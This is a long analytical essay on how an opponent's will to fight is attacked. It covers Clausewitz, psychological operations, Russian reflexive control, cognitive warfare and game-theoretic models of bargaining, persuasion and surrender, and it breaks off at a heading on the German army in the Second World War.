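# Removing an opponent's will to fight: influence, persuasion and the definition of warfare, from psychological operations to hypothetical AI

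## The will to fight and the military ideas about attacking it

The will to fight is the willingness of a person, force or nation to keep contesting a goal despite loss or hardship. Military writers have long treated it as something a commander can attack, alongside the enemy's soldiers, weapons and supplies. Suppose an army wants a town held by a garrison. The army might shell the garrison until nobody is left to fire back. Or the garrison's commander might count the guns on the hills, conclude that the town will fall whatever he does, and open the gates, though he would still rather keep it. A third possibility is that the garrison's soldiers stop caring who holds the town, perhaps because they have come to think the attackers have the better claim, or because the government that sent them no longer means anything to them. They then go home, even though they have food, ammunition and a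 fair chance of winning.

The army gets the town in each case. The garrison that opened its gates underwent a belief change, in which it still wanted the goal but now expected to lose, or to suffer more than the goal was worth. The garrison that went home underwent a preference change, in which it came to value the goal less or stopped wanting it. Soldiers tend to call both "breaking the enemy's will", but the two garrisons would react differently to the arrival of a relief column. The commander who had counted the guns would resume his defence, while the men who had gone home would have no more reason to fight than before.

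### Whose will, and what acts on it

An individual soldier's will to fight shows in whether he stays, shoots and obeys, or hides and deserts. The will of a unit, such as a company or battalion, shows in whether it holds together under fire, and depends on leadership, training and its members' loyalty to each other as much as on individual courage. A leader's will is the readiness of a commander or head of government to order the fight to continue. *National Will to Fight*, a study by McNerney, Connable and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, treats national will as the government's decision to continue or end military and other operations, and proposes a model of 15 variables that shape it. On this account, the public's weariness with a war matters to the extent that it influences the government.

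The will to fight can persist at one level after it has ended at another. Japan surrendered in 1945, but Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting in the Philippine jungle until 1974.

The American joint force still had no official definition of will to fight, Connable (2026) reported in *From the Editor*, which introduces a journal issue on the subject. He offers a working definition that his research teams distilled from more than 200 published works: "the disposition and decision to fight, act, or persevere as needed". A disposition is a standing tendency, while a decision is what someone does on a given day, and the two can differ. A demoralized soldier may stay in the trench because he fears his sergeant will shoot him, and a motivated one may surrender when the ammunition runs out. Connable and McNerney (2018), in *The Will to Fight and the Fate of Nations*, found a "dangerous misalignment"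 between American theories of war, which put will first, and American practice. McIntyre (2026), in *Preventing an Unacknowledged Assumption*, adds that American doctrine concentrates on destroying the enemy's will and omits preserving one's own, so planners assume it will be there.

Connable, McNerney and colleagues (2018), in *Will to Fight*, ran combat simulations with and without factors for the units' will to fight. Adding the factors changed the outcome every time, in some cases significantly. This is a good reason to include will in war games, but it is weaker evidence of how much will matters in real battles, because its effect in a simulation depends on the weight the builders give it.

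The rest of this section uses several terms for ways of acting on an opponent, which the garrison can illustrate. *Force* is physical action that destroys, injures or seizes, regardless of what the opponent wants, such as shelling the barracks. *Coercion* changes an opponent's choice by threatening or inflicting harm, as when the attackers warn that shelling will start at dawn unless the gates open. International lawyers use the word in a different sense. *Persuasion* uses communication, honest or dishonest, to change what someone believes or wants. An envoy who convinces the garrison that its king has already made peace has persuaded it. If the envoy is lying, this is also *manipulation*, which is influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgement. An *influence operation* is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience thinks or does, for a strategic purpose.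 An example would be a year of broadcasts and planted newspaper stories aimed at the townspeople before any army marches.

One act can fit two of these terms. For example, firing a shell that kills ten defenders is force against them and coercion against everyone who watched.

### Sun Tzu and Clausewitz

*The Art of War*, a Chinese treatise traditionally attributed to the general Sun Tzu and dated to around the fifth century BC, contains the most famous remark on the subject: "supreme excellence consists in breaking the enemy's resistance without fighting" (Lionel Giles's 1910 translation). It then ranks a general's options from best to worst: frustrating the enemy's plans, keeping the enemy's forces from joining up, attacking the army in the field, and besieging walled cities.

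Sun Tzu's praise for subduing an enemy without fighting seems to cover more than propaganda, although modern writers on propaganda like to claim it. He ranks attacking the enemy's plans first and its alliances second, ahead of attacking its army. An enemy whose plan has failed before the battle, or whose reinforcements never came, has sound reasons to give up, and the general who arranged this has kept an army in the field throughout. Most of what Sun Tzu recommends would make an enemy surrender because it expects to lose, not because it no longer wants what it was fighting for.

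Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, after his death, put will into the definition of war itself. War is "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will", in the translation that The Strategy Bridge (2020) quotes while complaining that Clausewitz left only fragments on what will is. One of the fragments is close to a formula. To overcome an enemy, Clausewitz writes, you must match your effort to his power of resistance, which is the product of two inseparable factors, the means at his disposal and the strength of his will. With R for resistance, M for means and W for will:

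R = M × W

Because Clausewitz multiplies the two factors, resistance falls to zero when either one does, however large the other is. The third garrison has a large M but a W of zero, so it offers no resistance. If he had added the factors, a garrison with full magazines would still resist to some degree after losing its will. Multiplication also means that halving the will reduces resistance as much as destroying half the guns.

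Clausewitz did not intend anyone to calculate with this formula. He thought an observer could more or less count the means but could gauge the will only roughly, from the strength of the motive behind it. Ollivant (2019), in *On Will and War*, thinks defence analysts have drawn the wrong lesson from that difficulty by studying capacity, which they can count, though willingness is far more important. Calling the two factors "inseparable" also complicates the formula, because destroying guns frightens gunners, so an attack on M usually lowers W as well (or raises it, if the bombardment makes the defenders angry enough). The formula doesn't show how anyone might lower W while leaving M alone, and the military ideas of the past sixty years or so are in large part competing answers to that question.

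### Psychological operations and information warfare

Psychological operations, or PSYOP, are the most modest of the military ideas about attacking the will to fight. They use military messaging to change the emotions, reasoning and behaviour of foreign audiences. *Cognitive Warfare*, a report from NATO's chief scientist, describes them as planned activities that use communication and other means on "approved audiences" to influence perceptions, attitudes and behaviour in support of political and military objectives. So someone in authority approves the audience, and the message has a specific purpose, such as getting a particular regiment to surrender.

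In *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Tanna Krewson, who drew up NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, and Peter Clarke, one of the main writers of its communications doctrine, give the example of a force trying to break the will of enemy troops. It bombards them heavily while using leaflets, broadcasts and online posts to tell them that their commanders have abandoned them. The bombardment is meant to make the abandonment feel real, not to take ground. Krewson and Clarke use the example to distinguish terms that even NATO staffs confuse. The messages are propaganda, which is only a way of delivering an idea. PSYOP is the capability that writes the messages and gets them to the soldiers. Information operations is the staff function that decides the effect is worth having and coordinates everything else to support it, including the bombardment. Strategic communications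 governs whether the force should be doing this at all.

The case also shows how much PSYOP can depend on force. A soldier under that bombardment may surrender because he believes the leaflet, because of the shells, or because the shells made the leaflet believable, and an observer cannot tell which from the surrender alone.

Information warfare, a wider idea, took hold in the American armed forces in the 1990s. It means hostile action against an opponent's information or the ways the opponent comes to know and believe things. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, two RAND researchers, argued in *The Advent of Netwar* (1996) that future conflicts would depend on "who knows what, when, where, and why". They distinguished cyberwar, which targets the information systems of an enemy's armed forces, from netwar, which targets what a whole society knows, or thinks it knows, about itself and the world.

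American doctrine mostly developed the military half. In a study for NATO's Innovation Hub, François du Cluzel (2021) draws on Stuart Green, a former US Navy commander, to list the five core capabilities of what the doctrine came to call information operations: electronic warfare, computer network operations, PSYOP, military deception and operational security. Only PSYOP regularly addresses what people want. The others do things like jam radar, corrupt databases, mislead the enemy or keep information from him. A commander whose radios are dead may not know where to fight but still be as eager to fight as ever. In Clausewitz's terms, much of information warfare attacks the enemy's means. Du Cluzel makes much the same point when he says its designers wanted it to support lethal action on the battlefield, not to bring lasting political success. There were exceptions, such as Richard Szafranski,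 a US Air Force colonel who argued in the same decade for targeting the enemy's will directly.

Russian officials drew the boundary of warfare differently. A 2011 Russian defence ministry document, quoted in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019), lists under "information war" damage to information systems, mass psychological campaigns to destabilise a society, and "forcing a State to make decisions in the interests of their opponents". Timothy Thomas, an American analyst who has followed Russian military writing for decades, considers the last phrase key. It restates a Soviet theory from the 1960s.

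### Reflexive control

Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, traces the theory of reflexive control to 1965 and to Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematician and psychologist. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) gives Lefebvre's definition of it as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions" to another. The controller supplies premises, without giving orders or needing to make threats, and the opponent draws from them a conclusion that it believes is its own.

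The target is the decision-maker, typically a commander or a national leadership. Soviet and Russian theorists describe this person as having a "filter", a stable set of concepts, knowledge and experience used to separate useful information from useless and true from false. The decision-maker sorts incoming reports through the filter, forms an idea of the situation, and then decides. The side trying to control that decision studies the filter for a weak link and sends in information that will pass. To do this, it tries to learn the opponent's favourite methods and doctrine, and if possible the habits and weaknesses of the particular officer in command.

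Major General M. D. Ionov, who wrote on the subject from the 1970s, includes among his techniques leaving an encircled enemy a route to withdraw. Suppose the attackers have surrounded the town and want the garrison to leave. If they block every road, the garrison's commander will reason that he has nothing to lose by holding on, so they leave one road thinly guarded. His scouts report the gap. He has been trained to save his force when he can, and he has seen besiegers run short of men. He concludes that the attackers have overstretched themselves, orders a breakout at night, and gives up the town believing he has outwitted them. The attackers may let the garrison go, or they may fire on it from positions along the road.

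Whether this works depends on how far each side thinks about the other's thinking. Colonel S. Leonenko, another Russian theorist, put numbers on it, which he called degrees of reflex:

- Attackers with degree 0 plan without regard to what the garrison will do. They close the ring and assault.
- With degree 1 they predict the garrison's behaviour, on the assumption that the garrison is not making predictions about them. They leave the road open and expect the garrison to take it.
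- With degree 2 they allow for a garrison that has degree 1 itself and is trying to explain why the gap exists. They therefore give it an explanation, say by marching a battalion off to another sector in full view.

A commander who suspects that the battalion marched off to mislead him will stay where he is, and the attackers will need another step to move him. According to this theory, the side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning. Analytical ability, general learning and, above all, knowledge of the enemy raise a side's degree.

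The commander in this story never stops wanting the town. The open road changes his beliefs about his options but not his values. Reflexive control generally takes the opponent's aims as fixed and uses them to steer him, and it can lead an eager enemy to attack in the wrong place just as well as it can lead a tired one to leave. It can also involve force. Ionov's first group of methods, "power pressure", ranges from ultimatums and shows of strength to limited strikes and demonstrations of ruthlessness. The other groups cover false information about the situation, interference with the enemy's decision-making procedure, and surprise, which gives him less time to decide.

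It is hard to say how well reflexive control works. Ionov warned that the enemy may notice and begin counter-control, and Leonenko thought that computers would make the tricks easier to see through. The best-known supposed success is American. Thomas reports that some Russians believe the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, lured the Soviet Union into spending itself to exhaustion trying to keep up. Establishing this would require showing both that Washington planned the effect and that the programme really drove Soviet spending. The term has also broadened over time. By 2019 Thomas was applying it to an email sent in 2012 to supporters of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The attachment, supposedly instructions for a rally, wrecked the files on their computers when they opened it. A definition that broad would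 include nearly every successful trick, so the many successes it covered would be little help in judging the theory.

### The three warfares

China's version is the "three warfares" of public opinion, psychological and legal warfare, which the country's leadership wrote into the People's Liberation Army's regulations for political work in 2003.

Public opinion warfare uses news, film and online media to keep China's own people resolute and persuade foreigners that its cause is just. Psychological warfare, the closest of the three to PSYOP, tries to frighten, discourage or divide opposing forces and their leaders. Legal warfare has no close counterpart in the Western list of capabilities. It uses statutes, treaties and legal argument to make China's position look rightful and the opponent's look unlawful. For example, a law declaring disputed waters to be Chinese lets Beijing describe another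 navy's patrol there as trespass. The patrol loses no ships, but its government may begin to doubt that its allies will support it, and some of its citizens may begin to doubt that their country's claim is worth defending. The citizens' doubt is closer to the case of the garrison that stops caring who holds the town than anything in reflexive control is.

NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's headquarters for developing new ways of fighting, now describes the Chinese understanding of cognitive warfare in the same terms, as the use of public opinion, psychological operations and legal influence to achieve victory. Chinese strategists have since added a "cognitive domain" of operations. Its aims, as du Cluzel quotes them, include ideological penetration and destroying troops' morale and cohesion. The research behind it includes brain science and artificial intelligence.

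### Cognitive warfare

"Cognitive warfare" is the newest term and the least settled. *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, a review of the literature, traces the term back to 1996 but finds that 94 per cent of the scholarly writing on it dates from 2021 or later. Much of that writing followed du Cluzel's study of June to November 2020. NATO's Allied Command Transformation sponsored the study, though the text carries a notice that it may not be quoted as NATO's position.

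Du Cluzel distinguishes information warfare, which aims to control the flow of information, from cognitive warfare, which targets what people do with information once they have it. The goal of cognitive warfare, in his words, is "not to attack what individuals think but rather the way they think". It targets "the whole of a nation's human capital", civilians as well as soldiers, and aims to damage their trust in elections, institutions, allies and the possibility of finding out what is true. The methods he describes include disinformation, real facts selected and exaggerated, advertising-style profiling of individuals, and weapons that act directly on the brain, which he discusses at length. Unlike the audience for older propaganda, people spread the material themselves, mostly without meaning to. He also thinks such a campaign can run without any link to armed engagement and can continue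 indefinitely, since it allows for no surrender or peace treaty. He writes that it embodies Sun Tzu's idea of combat without fighting.

A population that trusts nothing and reasons badly does not necessarily lose its will to fight. It may be apathetic, or it may be furious and easy to lead into a war. Degrading the way people think makes them less able to organise resistance, which is again partly an attack on their means. A campaign to make them give up a particular goal would still have to steer them towards that decision.

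NATO has changed how it defines cognitive warfare. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Cognitive Warfare* (2023) describes it as something one side does to another. It "includes activities" that affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting the cognition of individuals, groups or populations, to gain an advantage over an adversary. The current definition, from the concept that the alliance has since approved, is "the fight for cognitive superiority". Taking part in this fight consists of "deliberate, synchronized military and non-military activities", in peace, crisis and war, to gain, maintain and protect "cognitive advantage".

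Krewson and Clarke argue that cognitive warfare is a contest, as submarine warfare is, and that propaganda is a weapon used in it, like the torpedo in submarine warfare. They classify an act by its primary purpose. Destroying a bridge is cognitive warfare if the commander does it mainly to convince local people that their government cannot protect them. If he does it to cut a supply route and the people reach the same conclusion, the effect on their minds is a by-product.

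This definition doesn't separate warfare without force from warfare with it, since both an air strike and a rumour can count as cognitive warfare. Robert Green, in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026), would instead define cognitive warfare by its mechanism, profiling personal data to fit a message to each recipient, which would exclude the bridge example. The US Congress told the Department of War to produce a definition by 31 March 2026, but Green, writing in September, found that it had published none.

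The cases NATO's thinkers cite tend to involve force. In *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, Krewson (2025) describes how Islamist insurgents in Cabo Delgado province, Mozambique, used graphic propaganda, fabricated footage and false claims of conquest between 2019 and 2021 to empty towns before attacking them. By 2020 more than 400,000 people had left their homes, many of them, by Krewson's account, because of online rumours. But the insurgents were also assassinating local leaders and striking infrastructure, and rumours of their approach frightened people because of what they had done elsewhere.

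Her other main example involves less force, at least by the persuaders. After the chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, Russian officials, media and online accounts spread doubt about who was responsible. The United States had threatened the Syrian government with strikes, but it hesitated and then accepted a disarmament deal that Russia brokered. Krewson calls the result victory through "paralysed decision-making before the fight began". The Russian campaign may have helped, but the American government said publicly within days that it had high confidence that the Syrian government was responsible, so doubt about that can hardly have stopped it. The British parliament had voted against joining in, Congress was reluctant, and memories of Iraq also discouraged intervention. Krewson describes those memories as a wound that the Russian stories reopened, but she offers no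 way to tell how much the stories added.

Suppose the third garrison went home because of a campaign like the ones in these theories, lasting years, with no shelling, no threats and no army on the hills. Suppose also that the people running it wanted the town all along. They would have taken the town against the wishes its defenders had when the campaign began, but it is unclear whether this would be warfare. They would have achieved what Clausewitz says war is for without using the force he says war consists of. Sun Tzu might have called this the highest skill a general can have. Krewson holds that cognitive warfare "does not require physical force to achieve strategic effects", but concedes that, because armies alone cannot deal with it, the word "warfare" is "somewhat misleading". Critics of the concept would go much further.

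## How an opponent comes to stop contesting: beliefs, costs and desires

Clausewitz treated the strength of an enemy's will as a single quantity and multiplied it by his means. Economists and political scientists have since built models that separate will into parts. Whether a garrison keeps defending a town depends on how much it wants the town, how likely it thinks defeat is, and what losses it expects from fighting, and a change in any of these can lead it to surrender. The models leave out much of what makes people fight, but they allow exact answers to questions that military writers mostly leave vague, such as how much an attacker gains when the defender wants the town less.

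### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts by asking why two sides fight when both lose something by fighting and would do better to agree beforehand on the result it would produce. He gives the example of two people dividing $100, either of whom can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so any division that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

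The same reasoning gives the point at which a garrison gives in. Suppose the town and its district are worth V to the defender, the attacker would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would cost the defender C. A defender who fights keeps the prize with probability 1 − p and pays C whatever happens, so fighting is worth (1 − p)V − C. A defender who lets the attacker take a share x without a fight keeps (1 − x)V. Conceding is at least as good as fighting as long as

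x ≤ p + C/V

With V = 100, C = 10 and p = 0.6, fighting is worth 30 to the defender, so the defender will concede at most 70% of the prize. An attacker who values the prize equally and faces the same costs would fight rather than accept less than 50%. Any settlement that gives the attacker between 50% and 70% is therefore at least as good as fighting for both sides. If the attacker knows these numbers and can seize a share, leaving the defender to accept the loss or fight over it, the attacker will take exactly 70%.

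To get everything without a fight, the attacker must raise the right-hand side of the formula to 1, which it can do by changing any one of the three numbers.

| What happens to the defender | p | C | V | Most it will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.6 | 10 | 100 | 70% |
| The attacker informs or deceives it about the odds | 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 100% |
| The attacker coerces it with a threat of heavier losses | 0.6 | 40 | 100 | 100% |
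| The attacker changes what it wants | 0.6 | 10 | 25 | 100% |

The defender behaves identically in the last three rows. The worse odds and heavier expected losses are changes in the defender's beliefs, while the fall in V is a change in its preferences. The attacker can also combine smaller changes in all three, since odds of 0.75, expected losses of 15 and a V of 60 together produce total surrender.

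The garrison will surrender even if its belief is false. If the attacker's real chance of winning is still 0.6 but the garrison believes it is 0.9, the attacker gets the whole prize, which it values at 100. A fight would have been worth only 50 to it.

Fearon combines C and V into one term, the cost of war relative to what is at stake. He points out that this term would be large for two states with little to gain from beating each other, even if neither expected much damage. In his notation, the threat and the change of desire both appear as a rise in this term from 0.1 to 0.4.

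The difference appears when circumstances change. If the besiegers' guns leave, C drops back to 10 and the coerced garrison again refuses to concede more than 70%. The deceived garrison does the same if it learns the true odds. Neither change affects the garrison that values the town at 25. A relief column that cut the attacker's chances to 0.3 would reduce the most that garrison would concede to 70%, but a garrison that still valued the town at 100 would then concede no more than 40%. The relief column would make no difference only to a garrison that placed no value on the town (V = 0).

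The formula implies that a campaign aimed only at desires works by making an existing cost of fighting seem not worth bearing, unless it removes the desire completely. In a military dispute, that cost usually exists because someone has an army. When the prize is worth 100 to the defender, each extra unit of cost adds one percentage point to what he will concede; when it is worth 25, each unit adds four. Propaganda that makes him value the town less therefore makes the shelling more effective. But if fighting costs him nothing, C/V is zero for every positive V, so he will contest anything he wants at all, and lowering V changes nothing until it reaches zero.

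Since a bargain is always available in this model, Fearon has to explain why wars happen. One of his two main answers is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve and good reason to misrepresent it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks this problem would be especially severe between people and AI systems, whose abilities are hard to measure. Fearon's other answer is that the sides may be unable to commit to a settlement, because one of them will later have an incentive to break it and no authority exists to hold it to its word. Preference change eases part of this commitment problem, since an attacker need not fear that a garrison will try to retake a town it no longer wants.

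### What a weaker desire is worth to the attacker

In the bargaining model the defender either fights or gives in. Real defenders also fight harder or less hard. Gordon Tullock, an American economist, supplied the standard model of this in 1980, originally to study firms competing for political favours. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the work that followed, lists wars, lawsuits and election campaigns among its applications. Each side chooses an effort, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the attacker spends 30 and the defender 10, the attacker wins three times in four. Each side keeps its effort up to the point where one more unit would cost more than the extra chance of winning is worth. When both do this at once, side i, which values the prize at Vi and faces a rival who values it at Vj, spends

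effort of i = Vi²Vj / (Vi + Vj)²

If both sides value the prize at 100, each puts in effort worth 25 and has an even chance of winning. Each side's expected payoff is 25, the 50 it expects to win minus the 25 in effort.

Suppose a campaign lowers the defender's value to 25 and does nothing else. The defender's effort falls to 4, and the attacker, facing less resistance, cuts its own to 16. The defender's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%, and the attacker's payoff rises from 25 to 64 (80% of 100, less 16), so the campaign is worth up to 39 to the attacker. Of that gain, 30 comes from winning more often and 9 from spending less effort. The defender's payoff falls from 25 to 1 measured by its new values, or to 16 measured by its old ones. Which values to use is an ethical question outside the model.

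Here too, coercion can have the same effect on behaviour as a change of desire. Corchón shows that behaviour depends only on each side's cost of effort relative to the value it places on the prize. Quadrupling the cost of each unit of defence would therefore affect the fighting in the same way as cutting the value the defender places on the prize to a quarter.

One side's loss of will can make the other fight harder. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that the side that values the prize less cuts its effort when its rival comes to value the prize more. It also raises its effort when its rival comes to value the prize less. If the defender valued the prize at 200 and the attacker at 100, and a campaign cut the defender's value to 100, the attacker would raise its effort from about 22 to 25 because fighting had become more worthwhile. By Corchón's formula, an attacker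 who values the prize at 100 does better by fighting than by splitting it evenly once the defender's value drops below about 41. If the defender's value fell to 25, the attacker would do better to reject an offer of half the town and fight.

In Tullock's version nobody ever gives up entirely. Any effort, however small, beats an opponent who makes none, so the defender always finds it worthwhile to spend a little. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a serious flaw because one side does sometimes submit. He made the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. A side that does nothing then keeps some share of the prize, which Hirshleifer thought realistic because even an unopposed conqueror has trouble finding and extracting all the spoils. In his example one side values the prize at 400 and the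 other at 100. The keener side spends about 66. The other spends nothing and keeps about 7% of the prize, because resisting would cost more than it could recover. In this version, if one side wants the prize enough more than the other, the less keen side surrenders outright, even though neither is mistaken about anything.

### How far messages can move a rational defender

An attacker who wants to raise the defender's estimate of p has to be believed. Fearon shows why plain statements achieve little. If a tough-sounding claim would bring better terms and can be made without penalty, both the weak and the strong will make it, and a sensible listener learns nothing from it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had already told each other to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg",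 and they discounted the warning even though it was true.

Costly displays do better. *Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2022) models a newcomer who can spend resources to show his talent before competing with an incumbent. Only exceptionally talented newcomers find this worthwhile. When one does it, both contestants gain, the incumbent because he stops wasting effort on a contest he would probably lose. By the same logic, a garrison that surrenders after an honest demonstration of overwhelming strength may be better off than if it had fought and lost.

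*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much an attacker could gain by choosing the best possible evidence when the audience is rational in the Bayesian sense, meaning that it revises its beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Suppose the attacker may be strong or weak. A strong attacker would certainly take the town, and a weak one would take it three times in four. The garrison has the original V of 100 and C of 10, and its choice is now all or nothing. It will surrender if it thinks the attacker's overall chance of winning is at least 0.9, which requires it to put the probability that the attacker is strong at 0.6 or more (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9). It starts out at 0.3, so without further evidence it fights.

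Imagine 100 such sieges, 30 with a strong attacker and 70 with a weak one. If the garrisons learned the whole truth, 30 would surrender. The attackers can win more surrenders with evidence that is partly uninformative. Suppose they let the garrison's officers view the camp from a distance chosen so that a strong army always looks strong, while a weak one looks strong two times in seven. The officers will then report a strong-looking army in all 30 sieges with a strong attacker and in 20 of the 70 with a weak one. A garrison that receives such a report knows these odds, calculates that the chance of facing a strong attacker is 30 in 50, or 0.6, and surrenders. In the other 50 sieges, the officers see that the army is weak, and the garrison fights.

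So the best rule wins surrender half the time, although only three attackers in ten are strong and every garrison knows that the attacker chose the viewing distance to benefit itself. No rule can do better, because if even one more weak army looked strong, the chance that a strong-looking army was strong would fall below 0.6 and no garrison would surrender. A rational audience's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to its belief beforehand. Here half the garrisons end at 0.6 and half at zero, which averages 0.3, so the attacker can make some garrisons more afraid only by letting others become less afraid.

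Even this result rests on assumptions that strongly favour the attacker. The attacker must commit to the rule before the evidence comes in, the garrison must know the rule, and the attacker must not distort or hide what the officers see. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that such commitment exists in some settings, such as drug trials, whose sponsors have to register the design in advance, but generals seldom have it. A weak general who could rearrange the tents at the last minute would always do so. The officers would then see a strong-looking camp every time, so the garrison would rightly ignore their report and fight. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with less power to commit can never gain more than in their model, so no kind of communication with this garrison can achieve more than a half.

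The ceiling applies only to people who reason this well. A garrison that takes enemy leaflets at face value can surrender every time, however weak the attacker is. Reflexive control depends on such targets, or on commanders who think about the controller's motives but stop reasoning one step too early.

### Why changed desires have no such limit

Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly bar the sender from altering the receiver's payoffs. An attacker who can alter them can raise the ceiling on surrenders. Suppose a campaign reduces what the town is worth to the garrison from 100 to 80. The garrison now surrenders at odds of 0.875, which it reaches when it thinks the attacker is as likely to be strong as weak, and the best viewing rule produces surrender in 60 sieges out of 100. If the value falls to about 57, the garrison gives up at its original belief of 0.3, so all 100 sieges end in surrender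 without any evidence about the attacker's strength.

The rule about averages holds for beliefs because a belief about the enemy's army can be right or wrong, and the believer tries to get it right. No equivalent rule applies to desires, so if some garrisons come to want their towns less, others need not come to want theirs more. A campaign could in principle lower V for everyone, by any amount, while each soldier still reasons perfectly from what he now wants.

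This fact about the mathematics gives no reason to think that desires are easy to change. They may well be harder to change than beliefs, and only the record of actual surrenders can show how often anyone has changed them. A garrison that expects the campaign also has good reason, given its present values, to refuse to listen.

Many apparent changes of desire are changes of belief about the prize. If the garrison comes to believe that the town's wells have run dry, V falls, but what the soldiers want (a town with water) has not changed. The ceiling applies to the attacker again, because a rational garrison will treat rumours about the wells as it treats rumours about the enemy's guns. One test is whether correcting the belief would restore the old valuation. Finding the wells full would bring back soldiers who gave up because of them, but not soldiers who had stopped caring about the town.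 The test gives no clear answer for a soldier who has come to think that the attackers have the better claim to the town, since people disagree about whether a moral conviction is a belief, a desire or a mix of both.

### Giving up because others will

The garrison, treated so far as one person, consists of soldiers who each have to guess what the others will do. An attacker can exploit this without changing what most of them want or what they think of the attacker's army.

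Suppose 100 men are defending a wall, which will hold if at least 60 of them stay. A man who stays gains 10 if the wall holds and loses 20 if it falls, while a man who leaves gets nothing. He will stay only if he thinks the chance that enough others will stay is at least two thirds. If he puts that chance at 70%, staying is worth 1 to him, and at 60% it is worth −2. A rumour that lowers every man's estimate from 70% to 60% is therefore enough to make them all leave, even though each of them would have preferred to hold the wall.

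A false belief that the other defenders are leaving becomes true once enough men act on it, unlike a false belief about the enemy's guns, which stays false however many people hold it. Anyone who checks the rumour afterwards will therefore find it confirmed. An attacker can also change the beliefs of the majority by changing the preferences of a minority. If it persuades 41 of 100 defenders that the town isn't worth defending, and the other 59 find out, they learn that they are too few to hold the wall and have reason to leave too.

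Lehmann and Zhukov (2018) argue in *Until the Bitter End?* that surrender spreads from one battle to the next. Success in battle requires soldiers to fight as a unit, but each soldier decides whether to fight based on what he expects his comrades to do. To judge this, soldiers look to what others did in a similar position.

An occupier can use the same weakness against a population. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) models a regime that falls only if enough citizens join an uprising. The citizens are unsure how strong the regime is, and its propaganda, taken at face value, makes it look stronger than it is. In a 2007 draft, Edmond found that propaganda can improve a regime's chances even against perfectly rational citizens. The regime exploits the differences between their beliefs, since each citizen has to worry about what the others have concluded.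 The 2011 version distinguishes the quantity of information from its reliability, which have opposite effects on the regime's chances. A given percentage rise in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same rise in quantity, so Edmond predicts that an information revolution that raises both about equally will hurt the regime.

Doubt about his comrades makes a man more willing to fight when he could enjoy the victory without having helped to win it. Corchón describes this as the free-rider problem, in which each member of a group tries to leave the painful work to the rest. Such a man slackens when he is confident that others will fight, so an attacker would do better to tell him that his side is winning easily. Which message works depends on whether the man's own presence could make the difference, and the attacker may not know that.

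### Emotion, honour, identity and divided leadership

All these models assume that a person's motives stay fixed while the attacker changes one number, but being attacked usually changes people's motives. Suppose shelling raises the garrison's cost from 10 to 40, which should produce total surrender if V stayed the same. The shelling also makes the soldiers so angry that defeating these attackers becomes worth 400 to them. C/V is still 0.1, so they concede no more than before. The model can describe this result only after someone supplies the new V, because it has no way to predict the anger.

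Honour makes surrender itself a loss, whoever ends up with the town. A garrison that counts the shame of surrender as a loss of 5 holds out when its chance of defeat is 0.9 and yields only at 0.95. For some people no finite number can represent the loss, because defending the place is part of who they are and they would regard an offer to trade it as an insult. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, since states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, but he admits that custom can make them so. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and custom presumably ruled out alternating between the candidates.

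Leaders and followers may also differ in how much they value what is at stake and how much they would lose by fighting. Fearon treats each state as a single rational person. He sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their people suffer the costs, although he considers such cases very important in practice. A governor who values the town at 100 and would personally lose only 2 in a siege will concede at most 62%. His soldiers, who value it at 25 and would each lose 10, would hand over everything. Whether the town surrenders depends on whether the soldiers obey him, so the attacker has to decide whom to address.

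Even with the right numbers for everyone, the models would not predict individual cases well. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that if wars result from what the two sides cannot know about each other, an observer cannot know it either. Explaining why one dispute led to war and another did not is then, he argues, like explaining why a coin came up heads. Likewise, an attacker may know that a campaign has made the garrison more likely to surrender but be unable to predict whether it will do so tomorrow.

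## What the historical record shows about messages and surrender

A surrender does not by itself show whether the losers expected defeat, feared the harm of fighting on or had stopped caring, so researchers have mostly asked prisoners why they gave up. Martin Herz, who wrote leaflets for the Allies, explains in *Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* that intelligence officers could rarely watch how a unit fought after a particular leaflet had landed on it. Instead they counted the leaflets that prisoners were carrying, asked what the men remembered, and noted which leaflets German propagandists answered.

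Prisoners are a poor sample for judging whether leaflets cause surrender. The sample leaves out soldiers who read the same leaflet and kept fighting, and a prisoner has reason to tell his captors that their message impressed him. Stanley Sandler's history of American army PSYOP, *Cease Resistance*, describes the resulting dispute. Supporters of PSYOP point to the many prisoners who said that leaflets had influenced them. Sceptics reply that these men surrendered because American firepower had beaten them, though a man could have surrendered for both reasons.

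### The German army in the Second World War

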